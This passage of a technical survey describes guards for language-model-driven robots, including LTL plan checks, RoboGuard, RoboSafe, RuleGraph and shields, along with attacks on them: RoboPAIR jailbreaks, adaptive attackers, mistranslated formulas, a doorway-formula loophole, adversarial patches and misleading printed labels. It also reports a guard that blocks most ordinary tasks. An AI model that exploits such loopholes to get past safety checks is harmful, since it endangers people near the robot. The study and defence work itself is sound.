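| `¬turn_on(microwave) U remove(fork)` | The robot doesn't turn on the microwave until it removes the fork |
| `G(turn_on(stove) → F turn_off(stove))` | Whenever the robot turns on the stove, it later turns it off |

The "until" formula also requires the robot to remove the fork at some point, so every plan will fail the test if there is no fork in the microwave.

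LTL traditionally describes behaviour that goes on forever, but a plan ends, so here "always" means at every step of the plan and "later" means before the plan ends. A plan that finishes with the stove on therefore breaks the third formula.

To test a plan, software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as it reads each step of the plan. The plan satisfies the formula if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. For the stove formula, an accepting state "off" and a non-accepting state "on" are enough. An automaton can grow exponentially with the length of its formula, although Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice.

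### The safety chip: rules that people supply

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (ICRA 2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues check a robot's plan against rules that people write in English. GPT-4 translates each rule into an LTL formula, and an expert checks the translation, because even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Software then combines the formulas into one that requires every rule to hold, and builds a single automaton from it.

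The planner proposes one action at a time. The safety chip blocks an action if it breaks a rule or leaves no way to reach an accepting state. A robot may turn on the stove, since it can still turn it off, but it may not end the task with the stove on. After a block, a language model explains the problem and the planner tries again. In one example, the robot had to enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposed the bathroom, then the living room, and got the order right on its third attempt.

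The researchers tested the method in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order of rooms. The other also covered objects, with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| Planner | Room rules: runs without a violation | Room rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed |
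|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt, worded by experts | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% result is largely a consequence of the experiment's design. The simulator gave the safety chip the truth value of each proposition, and a run counted as unsafe only if it broke the formulas that the chip enforced. The drop in performance when no expert checked the translated rules is more informative. Mistranslated rules let violations through and also stopped the robot from finishing harmless tasks.

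On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the safety chip again had no violations and completed 98% of tasks. A planner with the rules in its prompt obeyed them in 34% of all runs and in none with more than five rules. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the safety chip stopped the robot, while the other planners continued and broke the rules.

The weakness is that someone has to think of every rule in advance and name the objects involved. If a visitor leaves a drill on the floor, no rule covers it until someone writes one.

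### RoboGuard: rules that a model writes for the scene

Ravichandran and colleagues designed RoboGuard to write the formulas while the robot works. Before deployment, the operator supplies a few general rules and a description of the functions the planner can call. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. The functions included "goto" and "inspect"; "inspect" sends the robot to an object and asks a vision-language model about it.

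RoboGuard then checks each plan as follows:

1. It sends the rules, the function descriptions and the current scene graph to a separate language model, which the researchers call the root of trust.
2. This model works through the rules one at a time, writes down its reasoning and returns LTL formulas. Each proposition applies a function to a name from the scene graph, as in `goto(region_1)`.
3. Conventional software joins the formulas with "and" and builds an automaton.
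4. The software converts the planner's plan into a sequence of the same propositions and runs it through the automaton.
5. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the algorithm returns the safety formula in place of the plan.

The root-of-trust model never receives the user's request, so disguising a harmful request has no direct effect on the formulas, even if it works on the planner. But the two models are not fully separate, because the tests used GPT-4o for both. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may share the planner's weaknesses if both are the same model. If GPT-4o fails to identify two cleaning products as dangerous together, the planner may tell the robot to mix them and the root of trust may write no formula against it.

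Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last two steps as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows. But the published algorithm accepts or rejects the whole plan, so a robot asked to check a window and then drive into a person will do neither.

### A person, a drill and a doorway

One of the paper's examples takes place in a building with several people, tools and a doorway. In a reduced version, a person is standing in the region `ground_21`, a drill is nearby, and the robot can also reach an empty region, `ground_5`, with a desk. From the general rules, the root-of-trust model wrote these formulas:

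| General rule | Formula | The model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm anyone | `G(¬goto(ground_21))` | The robot could collide with the person there |
| Do not harm anyone | `G(¬inspect(drill_1))` | The drill could serve as a weapon |
| Do not harm anyone | `G(goto(doorway_1) → F(¬goto(doorway_1)))` | The robot must not block the doorway |
| Respect privacy | `G(¬inspect(person_1))` | Inspecting a person would invade their privacy |

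An automaton for all four needs three states. It starts in "clear", which is accepting. When the robot goes to the doorway, the automaton moves to "doorway", which is not accepting, and the next permitted action moves it back to "clear". Any forbidden action moves it to "violated", where it stays.

Suppose one user asks what is on the desk and another wants the robot to threaten the person with the drill.

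| Step | Safe plan | State afterwards | Unsafe plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(doorway_1)` | Doorway | `goto(doorway_1)` | Doorway |
| 2 | `goto(ground_5)` | Clear | `inspect(drill_1)` | Violated |
| 3 | `inspect(desk_1)` | Clear | `goto(ground_21)` | Violated |

RoboGuard accepts the safe plan and rejects the unsafe one. It would also reject a plan consisting only of `goto(doorway_1)`, because the automaton would finish in the "doorway" state.

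The same formulas block some ordinary requests, such as checking whether the drill is charged or taking a message to the person in `ground_21`. A better formula would distinguish approaching somebody slowly from driving into them, but the planner's "goto" function has no setting for speed or distance.

### RoboGuard's results

The table compares RoboGuard's simulated results with those of the undefended planner. In the adaptive tests, the automated attack RoboPAIR ran directly against the guarded robot and received progressively more information about RoboGuard.

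| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.25% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, attacker learns whether the plan passed | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, attacker also has the scene graph | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, attacker also has the formulas and the reasoning | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, full access | – | 5.2% |

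Full access roughly doubled the attacks' success rate, but the defence still blocked about 19 attacks in 20. Each attack used only 15 calls to a language model, so an attacker who made more calls might do better. RoboGuard needs one call and about 4,300 tokens for each check.

The written reasoning in step 2 makes the RoboPAIR attack succeed much less often. In the simulated office building, the attack succeeded in 4.3% of runs against the full system and in 12.8% when the root-of-trust model had to give its formulas without reasoning first. Making the model's output more random raised the success rate without reasoning to 25.7% but did not change the rate against the full system.

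On the real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 of RoboPAIR's harmful requests, every one of which had worked without a guard. If the requests were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. They were five rewordings of each of seven behaviours, so the rate could be higher still. In one run, the planner was told to find a person and collide with them. The scene graph contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot's mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and stopped the approach.

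With RoboGuard, the robot also completed every safe task, in simulation and in the real world. But those tasks, such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding a lost computer, seldom require the robot to approach anyone. In a separate disaster-response test, the safe tasks included triaging people, and RoboGuard allowed them, but the researchers had replaced the rules about privacy and harm with rules against obstructing first responders and entering hazardous areas. A care robot would need to approach people while following the rule against harm, and this combination remains untested.

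### The guarantee covers only the formulas

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final stage always returns output that satisfies the safety formulas, whatever plan it receives. The theorem doesn't cover the translation of "do not harm anyone" into those formulas. If the root-of-trust model leaves a hazard out of the formulas, the automaton will accept a dangerous plan because the plan still satisfies them.

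All the failures in the paper's own tests came from this step. The model had trouble with rules about time and with objects that have two uses, such as a hammer, which is a tool and also a possible weapon. The doorway formula is also weaker than the model's stated reason for it, which was that the robot must leave immediately. F requires only that the robot do something else before the plan ends. If the software counts a call to "answer", a function that replies to the user without moving the robot, as a step, then a plan can pass the check by going to the doorway and calling "answer" there, which leaves the robot in the doorway.

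*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on longer tasks and traced every harmful plan it accepted to a wrong formula. In one case, the user wanted the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The model wrote `G(¬switchoff(oven))`, which forbids the robot to turn the oven off, so RoboGuard accepted the dangerous plan.

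In another case, the plan moved a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet. The formulas prohibited only switching the detector off, and one of them required the detector to end up on the shelf the attacker had chosen. That requirement is puzzling, because a model that never receives the request should have no basis for choosing that shelf. The original design keeps the request from the root-of-trust model, but the retest may not have done so.

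A different logic could express some of the missing conditions. RoboGuard uses linear temporal logic, which deals with the order of steps, whereas signal temporal logic (STL) deals with measured quantities and time limits. In STL, a developer can require the robot to stay at least 0.5 metres from a person for the next 30 seconds:

`G`<sub>[0,30]</sub>(distance − 0.5 ≥ 0)

STL also measures how well a movement satisfies the rule, by taking the smallest margin over the whole period. If the robot's closest distance is 0.6 metres, the result is +0.1, and if it is 0.3 metres, the result is −0.2. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety, and their design would allow another logic. But STL needs a predicted path, which a plan made of "goto" calls doesn't contain. Checking is also harder, because verification is generally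 decidable for LTL but not for STL, as Tumova and colleagues note.

Liu and colleagues consider rule coverage the main bottleneck for plan checks in general. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate scene graph, because it cannot write a formula about a person who is missing from the graph.

### RoboSafe: testing the current state and the recent steps

Most of the formulas in the RoboGuard example forbid an action outright. "Turn on the microwave" needs a different test, because its safety depends on what is inside the microwave. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guard that examines the robot's current state before each action and tracks what the robot has already done.

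RoboSafe uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is separate from the planner. Before each action, this model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp. The software then searches a memory of earlier cases for the three that best match the present one. For each case it calculates

score = ω [0.6 × (similarity of the actions) + 0.4 × (similarity of the contexts)]

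where ω gives extra weight to whichever label, "benign" or "risky", is rarer in the memory. A case with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.74 before this weighting.

With these cases as examples, the guard model writes out why the action might be dangerous and then writes predicates, short pieces of code that return true or false. One predicate tests whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. The Python interpreter runs the predicates, and RoboSafe blocks the action if any of them detects a risk.

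The software then adds the case to the memory if its predicates ran without errors. This lets the guard learn from experience, but a predicate can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Such a predicate could stay in the memory and influence later decisions.

For temporal hazards, the guard model reads the user's instruction at the start of the task and derives three types of rules. RoboSafe runs these rules as code, but they correspond closely to LTL formulas.

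| Rule | Example | Equivalent in LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Take the fork out before turning on the microwave | `¬turn_on(microwave) U remove(fork)` |
| Obligation | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on | `G(turn_on(stove) → (X turn_off(stove) ∨ X X turn_off(stove)))` |
| Adjacency | Follow a trigger action *a* immediately with a response *b* | `G(a → X b)` |

When the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. This suits temporal hazards better than a refusal, because stopping the robot would not turn off a stove that is already on.

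The researchers tested RoboSafe on SafeAgentBench with three planner designs, all running on GPT-4o. They compared it with several other guards, including ThinkSafe, which asks a language model whether each action is harmful, and AgentSpec, which applies rules that people write in a small programming language. The averages were:

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
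|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.11% | 96.22% | 10.00% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.56% | 24.11% | 6.00% |
| AgentSpec | 66.22% | 91.22% | 9.33% |
| RoboSafe | 4.78% | 89.00% | 36.67% |

RoboSafe refused 89.89% of the hazardous tasks for the correct reason. ThinkSafe prevented nearly as much harm, but with it the robot could finish only a quarter of its ordinary work. These figures may favour RoboSafe, because its memory started with eight cases from the same benchmark. In the independent guardrail benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a robot with RoboSafe completed only 11.33% of safe tasks.

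The last column is the main evidence on temporal hazards. The robot produced a plan that met every time constraint for 36.67% of long tasks, or about 18 of 50. This is more than three times the rate without a guard, but nearly two thirds of the tasks still had no safe plan. Some of those failures would be harmless, since a planner can also fail by getting stuck, but an operator still could not leave the robot unsupervised with a stove.

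Disguising the requests hardly changed the results, with 5.22% of harmful tasks carried out. The researchers attribute this to the guard's reliance on observations and past actions, which the disguise doesn't alter. But the guard model receives the instruction when it derives the temporal rules and when the software searches the memory. An adaptive attacker could try to influence this guard through the instruction, a route that RoboGuard's design closes off.

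In two demonstrations on a small robot arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure of a person. Both times, the arm had already picked up the object and was still holding it when it stopped.

### Keeping the harmless part of a request

RoboGuard rejects a whole plan if one step is bad. RuleGraph, a method by Taheri and colleagues, is designed to remove the harmful part of a request and carry out the rest.

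A language model first turns six general principles into plain-language rules for the objects in the scene, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". It does this without access to the user's request. Another stage splits the request into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole, so it can also detect parts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The legitimate parts form a safe goal.

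RuleGraph then writes a separate plan towards that goal for each relevant rule. A simulator checks that every action is physically possible, and a model acting as judge decides whether the plan obeys its rule. The planner gets up to seven attempts. The judge never receives the planner's explanation of why its plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway its decision. RuleGraph next combines the rules in pairs and asks for a new plan that obeys both, repeating this until one plan obeys them all. With *n* rules, this takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, rounded up.

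In one example, the user asks the robot to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph drops the bottle from the goal. Three rules remain relevant, so it writes three plans. It merges two of them, then combines the result with the third.

Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on RoboPAIR versions of RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests and on 97 longer requests of their own, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a single harmful task. They also tested SafePlan, which screens the request, writes conditions for the task and checks the plan against them. They counted a response as correct if the robot refused a wholly harmful request, or completed all the harmless parts of a mixed request and nothing else.

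| Defence | Attack succeeded: 70 harmful requests | Attack succeeded: 97 longer requests | Correct response: 70 harmful requests | Correct response: 97 longer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.57% | 100% | 1.43% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 9.28% | 82.86% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 5.15% | 94.29% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 98.57% | 83.51% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely safe requests in a further test. No attack succeeded when the attacker could follow its internal decisions. When the researchers gave all the rules to one planning stage instead of building the plan rule by rule, the attack success rate on the longer requests rose only to 2.06%, but correct responses fell from 83.51% to 67.01%. Planning rule by rule therefore mainly helps the robot finish legitimate tasks, and the earlier stages provide most of the protection.

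This is a substantial improvement on mixed requests, although RoboGuard scores low there partly because it was not designed to save the harmless part. RuleGraph has no formal guarantee, because language models make all the safety judgements. It also needs many more model calls than RoboGuard. The living-room example has five planning stages, and each needs at least one call to write a plan and one to judge it. That makes at least ten calls on top of the earlier steps, and up to 70 if every stage uses all seven attempts.

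### Building a shield in advance

Shield synthesis computes the right response to every possible situation before the robot starts. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez apply it to a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each order into a 17-bit code for the gait, speed, turning and posture. A 20-bit code describes the conditions, including the terrain, slope, distance to obstacles and battery level.

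The developer writes safety rules in a form of LTL that can compare numbers:

`G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)`

`G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)`

The software treats these rules as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings can change in any way the developer's assumptions allow, and the robot has to choose an action that breaks no rule. If the robot has a winning strategy, the software stores it as a table of states and responses, called a shield. If no winning strategy exists, no shield can guarantee the rules, and the developer has to relax them or make stronger assumptions about the surroundings.

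A shield that accounts for every possible future prevents violations that can occur when only the next action is checked. Suppose a robot can slow down by at most four speed levels per step, the ground may become slippery at any moment, and the speed limit on slippery ground is 3. Checking only the next action would allow a speed of 10 on dry ground, but if the ground then became slippery, the robot could slow only to 6. A shield would keep the speed at 7 or below on dry ground so that the robot could slow to 3 in one step.

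While the robot is operating, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. If the user orders a fast gallop on slippery ground, the robot might trot at a moderate speed instead. Another language model explains the change to the user, but no language model can override the shield.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four simulated robots. With a person giving the orders, the unshielded robots broke the rules 495 times in total. With a language model, they did so 560 times, or 356 times if the model received explanations of earlier corrections. The shielded robots never broke a rule, as the mathematics guarantees, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

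Looking up a response took about 0.1 milliseconds, fast enough for a robot that updates its movements 50 times a second. Protection slowed the robots, however. When given odd or vague orders, such as a request to show how nervous they were, the protected robots averaged a speed level of 7.08 and the unprotected ones 10.95.

A shield gives a stronger guarantee than RoboGuard because people write its rules and the calculation covers every sequence of events that the assumptions allow. But it can act only on what its 20 bits describe. They record how close an obstacle is, but not whether it is a box or a child, or whether a cupboard contains bleach. Each added bit doubles the number of situations to consider, so the method suits walking and driving much better than a rule like "do not harm anyone" in a kitchen. The shield also depends on correct sensor readings, and will let the robot gallop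 across a wet floor if a sensor reports it as dry.

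## Checking that the scene description is right

A plan check that works perfectly can still approve a harmful plan if the scene description is false, for example if a person is missing from RoboGuard's map. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may only need to forge an object's position, because the planner then produces the wrong plan even though it follows the user's request. Yet only 4 of the 58 attack studies and 8 of the 61 defence studies in their survey cover the robot's record of the world.

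### How a scene description goes wrong

The robot can miss an object, mislabel one, fail to detect that one has moved, or record something false because somebody has deceived it.

Ordinary perception errors are common enough to matter. In *Navigate or Relocate?* (2026), a simulated robot had to go around obstacles or move them to reach a goal. With a realistic mapping system, it succeeded in 21 of 25 trials. It failed when the system put an object in the wrong place or merged two neighbouring objects. In a home, the same kind of error could merge a toddler with the armchair beside her, so that the map no longer showed the toddler.

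A correct map also goes out of date, sometimes because of the robot's own actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes a ball from under a table and leaves it beside a tree. If the robot uses the original map for the next instruction, it looks for the ball under the table.

Attackers can use signs and labels to introduce errors. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed printed text in simulated homes, and the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). In three runs, it picked up a knife. The robot stored the false label in its three-dimensional map, where it remained after the text was out of view. In several runs, the robot explored elsewhere for a few seconds, then used only the map to return for the wrong object.

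Printed text does not fool the robot's standard object detector, so the researchers added a classifier that is vulnerable to it. They had already confirmed this weakness in a separate navigation system built on the same kind of classifier. A stricter confidence threshold would not have filtered out the false labels, because they scored in the same range as the real objects.

### How old a recorded position can be

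Suppose the robot refreshes its map every 2 seconds and a person walks at 1.4 metres per second. Just before a refresh, the person can be up to 2.8 metres from their recorded position. If a rule requires a true distance of at least 0.5 metres, the recorded distance has to be at least 3.3 metres.

This is enough only if the robot can stop instantly. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate the time a robot needs as its reaction time plus its braking time, with a safety margin on top. The person keeps walking during that time, and the robot keeps rolling. Leaving out the extra time margin, the recorded distance *D* has to satisfy

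*D* ≥ *s* + *v*<sub>p</sub>(*T* + *t* + *v*<sub>r</sub>/*a*) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t* + *v*<sub>r</sub>²/(2*a*)

Here *s* is the distance the rule requires, *v*<sub>p</sub> the person's speed, *T* the age of the recorded position, *t* the robot's reaction time, *v*<sub>r</sub> its speed and *a* its braking deceleration. A robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.7 seconds and about 0.23 metres to stop. If the recorded position is 2 seconds old, the rule requires a recorded distance of 0.5 + 1.4 × 2.7 + 0.23, or about 4.5 metres, which few kitchens are large enough to allow.

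The same formula gives the oldest position that is still safe to use at a given distance:

*T* ≤ (*D* − *s* − robot's stopping distance) / *v*<sub>p</sub> − robot's stopping time

| Recorded distance | Robot's speed | Oldest usable position |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 3 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | None |
| 1.5 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 s |

To keep moving at 0.5 metres per second with a person 2 metres away, the robot needs to update the person's position about five times a second. At 1.5 metres no refresh rate is high enough, and the robot has to slow down. The 0.2-second limit at 2 metres is counted from the moment the camera takes the picture, so 0.3 seconds of image processing would already exceed it. A running child would need a larger margin.

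Different objects can have different time limits, since a sofa's position may stay valid for weeks. For people, a single check before a plan that takes several minutes is not enough, so the software has to repeat the check as the robot moves.

### Comparing one sensor with another

The best results against deliberate deception come from comparing camera images with readings from the sensors in the robot's joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) tested this against adversarial patches, patterns that disrupt a model's vision, in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They had noticed that patches effective across many tasks also distort how the model represents the robot's own arm.

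The joint sensors, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration determine where the arm should appear in the image. The software then measures how closely each part of the image resembles the arm in the model's visual features, and converts the results into weights π<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1. The mismatch is

mismatch = √(Σ π<sub>k</sub> *d*<sub>k</sub>²)

where *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance from image part *k* to the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, the mismatch is zero. If 20% of it lies 10 units away, the mismatch is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5. When the mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the vision network until the mismatch falls or it reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

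On a real arm running OpenVLA, the method detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the robot completed the task in 16. The robot completed 5 of 20 without the defence, and 19 of 20 when there was no attack. In simulation, the attacks cut OpenVLA's success to 10% or less in each of four groups of tasks, and the defence raised it to between 40% and 75%. Changes in lighting and background did not seriously affect detection.

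The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, including one designed with full knowledge of the mismatch score. Patches that evaded detection lost most of their effect on the robot, but this test covered only OpenVLA on one group of tasks. The method's main limitation is that it checks only the model's perception of the robot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack changing only the appearance of an object, such as a cup, could go undetected.

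For other objects, the robot can compare its camera's detections with those of a depth sensor such as LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks on self-driving cars, proposes flagging any object that the LiDAR detects but the camera does not. It also warns against deleting such objects, because a camera can miss a real obstacle in poor light. It is safer to treat the space as occupied until another measurement shows whether something is there.

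Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that the scene description is right either. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes an attack that would deceive camera and LiDAR together. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), vehicle systems that stopped when LiDAR data disappeared still accepted false data that looked plausible. The paper therefore recommends protecting the sensor's software first, for example by allowing only signed updates, and using comparisons between sensors as a second layer.

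Touch could also reveal a false record, such as when a gripper closes on nothing where the map shows a cup. But touch is a poor way to detect a person in the robot's path, because the robot has to make contact with the person first.

### Checking again over time

A robot can also check its stored map against what it sees now. The system in *Learning to Evolve* (2026) compares the positions, types and relationships of nearby objects with those in the map. If the difference is too large, the robot scans the area, corrects the map and makes a new plan.

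Objects out of view need a different rule. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) marks every stored object as unseen at the start of a task, so the robot has to confirm where it is before using it. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (2025) gives each object a score for how likely it is to still be where the robot last saw it. The score falls over time, and the robot goes back to check recorded locations that are probably out of date.

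Robots are more reliable when they update their maps. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that DynaMem, which updates its map, succeeded in 70% of pick-and-drop tasks in changing surroundings, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes a method that removed all 26 outdated map entries after objects were moved in five simulated homes, while an earlier system removed 38.5%. On a real robot, correcting the map shortened the total distance travelled over seven search tasks from 103 to 76 metres.

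These experiments tested ordinary changes, not deception. A false label on a cupboard may look the same on every visit and from most angles, so repeated checks could make the robot more confident in the error. Checks over time are better suited to catching false objects that appear suddenly or move implausibly. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, cites several detectors that use such inconsistencies to find forged signals.

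### Three-dimensional scene models

A robot can combine many views into a single three-dimensional model instead of comparing images one at a time. One popular method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the model, viewed from each camera position, matches the photograph taken there. An object that appears in only one photograph conflicts with the others, so the process tends to remove it.

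*StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that consistency between viewpoints weakens crude forgeries. But a targeted attack inserted a false object that was clearly visible from one chosen viewpoint and barely affected the others. The attacker has to be able to interfere with the data used to build the model, which is harder than leaving a misleading sign in a room. The tests show that a scene model can be consistent from most viewpoints and still contain a forgery, but they used standard image collections, so they don't measure how often a robot would act on the false object.

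### Recording where each fact came from

Provenance is a record of where a fact came from. An entry might record that the front camera detected a person in `ground_21` at 14:03:07 with a confidence of 0.93. A plan check can then reject a position that is too old, or avoid treating the text on a sign as proof that a room is empty. Liu and colleagues recommend labelling information that reaches the planner with its source, authority, freshness and the actions it may influence.

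*WorldLines* (2026) applies part of this idea to household memory by storing what the robot saw separately from what somebody told it. The design in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the model each object's approximate position before every decision, along with how certain and how recent that estimate is. A cautious plan check could let any source add a restriction but require a recent sensor reading to remove one. For example, a robot told that a child is in the kitchen would stay out, and if later told that the child had left, it would look before entering. However, an attacker could keep the robot idle with false warnings.

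*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes software that links each fact to a timestamped observation, and each update to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record. On 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot, the software detected all 412 corruptions that Li introduced and increased storage by only 1.72%. The early version rechecks the whole log before each addition, which makes it too slow for continuous use. It took 52 seconds to add 500 updates.

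This protects the log against tampering, but it doesn't protect the robot from false sensor readings. If a camera misreads a label, the software will store the mistake unchanged. Provenance records help an investigator find the faulty observation afterwards, although the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no robot benchmark that scores whether such records can explain a wrong physical action.

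### Treating unknown space as occupied

A map that marks space only as "free" or "occupied" can't represent places the robot hasn't seen. If the software treats unseen space as free, the robot is allowed to drive or swing its arm through any area it missed. A safer map has a third value, "unknown", which the plan check treats as occupied. Space the robot saw as free should also revert to unknown after a time limit, which the staleness formula can supply.

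Logic supports this rule more than experiments do. The rule protects against missing information, such as when a camera is blocked, but not against a sensor that falsely reports clear space. It also makes exploration difficult, because a robot has almost no information about a new building. One compromise is to let the robot look into unknown space from where it stands and enter only the parts it has just seen to be clear.

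### Early warnings from vision-language models

A vision-language model that processes the camera feed could in principle detect a danger that is missing from the map. Farooq and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision). The models classified situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe in 25 recordings of robots moving around people and obstacles, with 34,912 labelled frames. They had no special training for the task.

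The researchers varied the number of recent images from 2 to 32 and ran each version with and without data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles. This gave 96 configurations. The labels depended mainly on distance. In the outdoor recordings, for example, "unsafe" meant that something was less than 0.5 metres away.

The best configuration classified 73.4% of frames correctly. But 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

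The models did better at warning in advance, but their timing was poor. The researchers examined how 24 of the configurations handled 86 unsafe events, counting a "potentially unsafe" answer as a warning. They considered a warning usable if it left enough time to react and brake but came no more than 5 seconds earlier than necessary. Two configurations gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. The configuration with the most usable warnings gave them for only 19 events (22%). It warned too early for 49 events and too late for 11, and gave no warning for 7.

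An early warning can be useful because it lets the robot slow down or look again. But high coverage alone is weak evidence that the warnings are good, since a model that warned constantly would also cover nearly every event. The study replayed recordings of ordinary navigation, so it didn't test deliberate deception or how a robot would respond to the warnings. Larger or newer models may do better but may also take longer to answer.

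A laser scanner offers a simpler way to detect close obstacles. In one of the three sets of recordings, frames were labelled unsafe when the robot's front laser scanner measured anything closer than 0.35 metres, so comparing the laser reading with that threshold would have identified those frames without a language model.

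## Limiting motion by physical constraints

A robot with an accurate scene description and a plan that breaks no rules can still fail or cause harm when it moves. An object may be out of reach, a microwave may already be in use, or the arm may swing too fast past a person. A feasibility check tests whether an action is possible in the current situation, and a physical filter, which also works with a VLA, then limits the motion.

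### Whether the robot can do it

In robotics, an affordance is an action that an object allows a robot to perform. A cup within reach affords grasping, but a locked drawer does not afford opening. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early way of combining affordances with a language model, and reports tests of it in an office kitchen. The paper starts from the problem that a language model asked to help with a spill may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if there isn't one.

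SayCan gives the model a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and the model scores how useful each would be as the next step. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the camera image how likely each skill is to succeed. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

score = *p*(skill is a useful next step) × *p*(skill succeeds from here)

Suppose the user asks for an apple and none is in view. The model might score "pick up the apple" at 0.6 and "find an apple" at 0.3, while the success estimates are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its success estimate gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first. It then scores all the skills again for the next step.

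SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions in a replica of the kitchen, compared with 67% without the success estimates. The difference was largest (64% against 18%) for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it had already finished part of the task. The robot completed 74% of all 101 instructions.

SayCan improves competence more than safety. It scores an action by multiplying an estimate of how well it serves the request by an estimate of how likely it is to succeed, so a harmful action that is easy and serves the request, such as putting a fork in the microwave, also scores well.

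### Missing preconditions

A precondition check tests specific requirements, so unlike a low success estimate, it can identify what is wrong and suggest a remedy. The simulator in RuleGraph, the planning method by Taheri and colleagues, rejects a "grab" action if the object is somewhere else or the robot's hands are full. Ordinary code can do this when the scene description contains the relevant facts. Checking is harder when the robot has to recognise from an image that a microwave is running or a cloth is dirty.

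*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark in the AI2-THOR simulator. In about half of its tasks, an object is occupied, already used or dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention it. The paper's precondition check, also called ADAPT, runs before the robot uses a type of object known to have such problems. A vision-language model compares the current view with reference pictures of a usable object and an unusable one. If the object appears unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or washing a dirty cloth, and the robot then resumes the original action.

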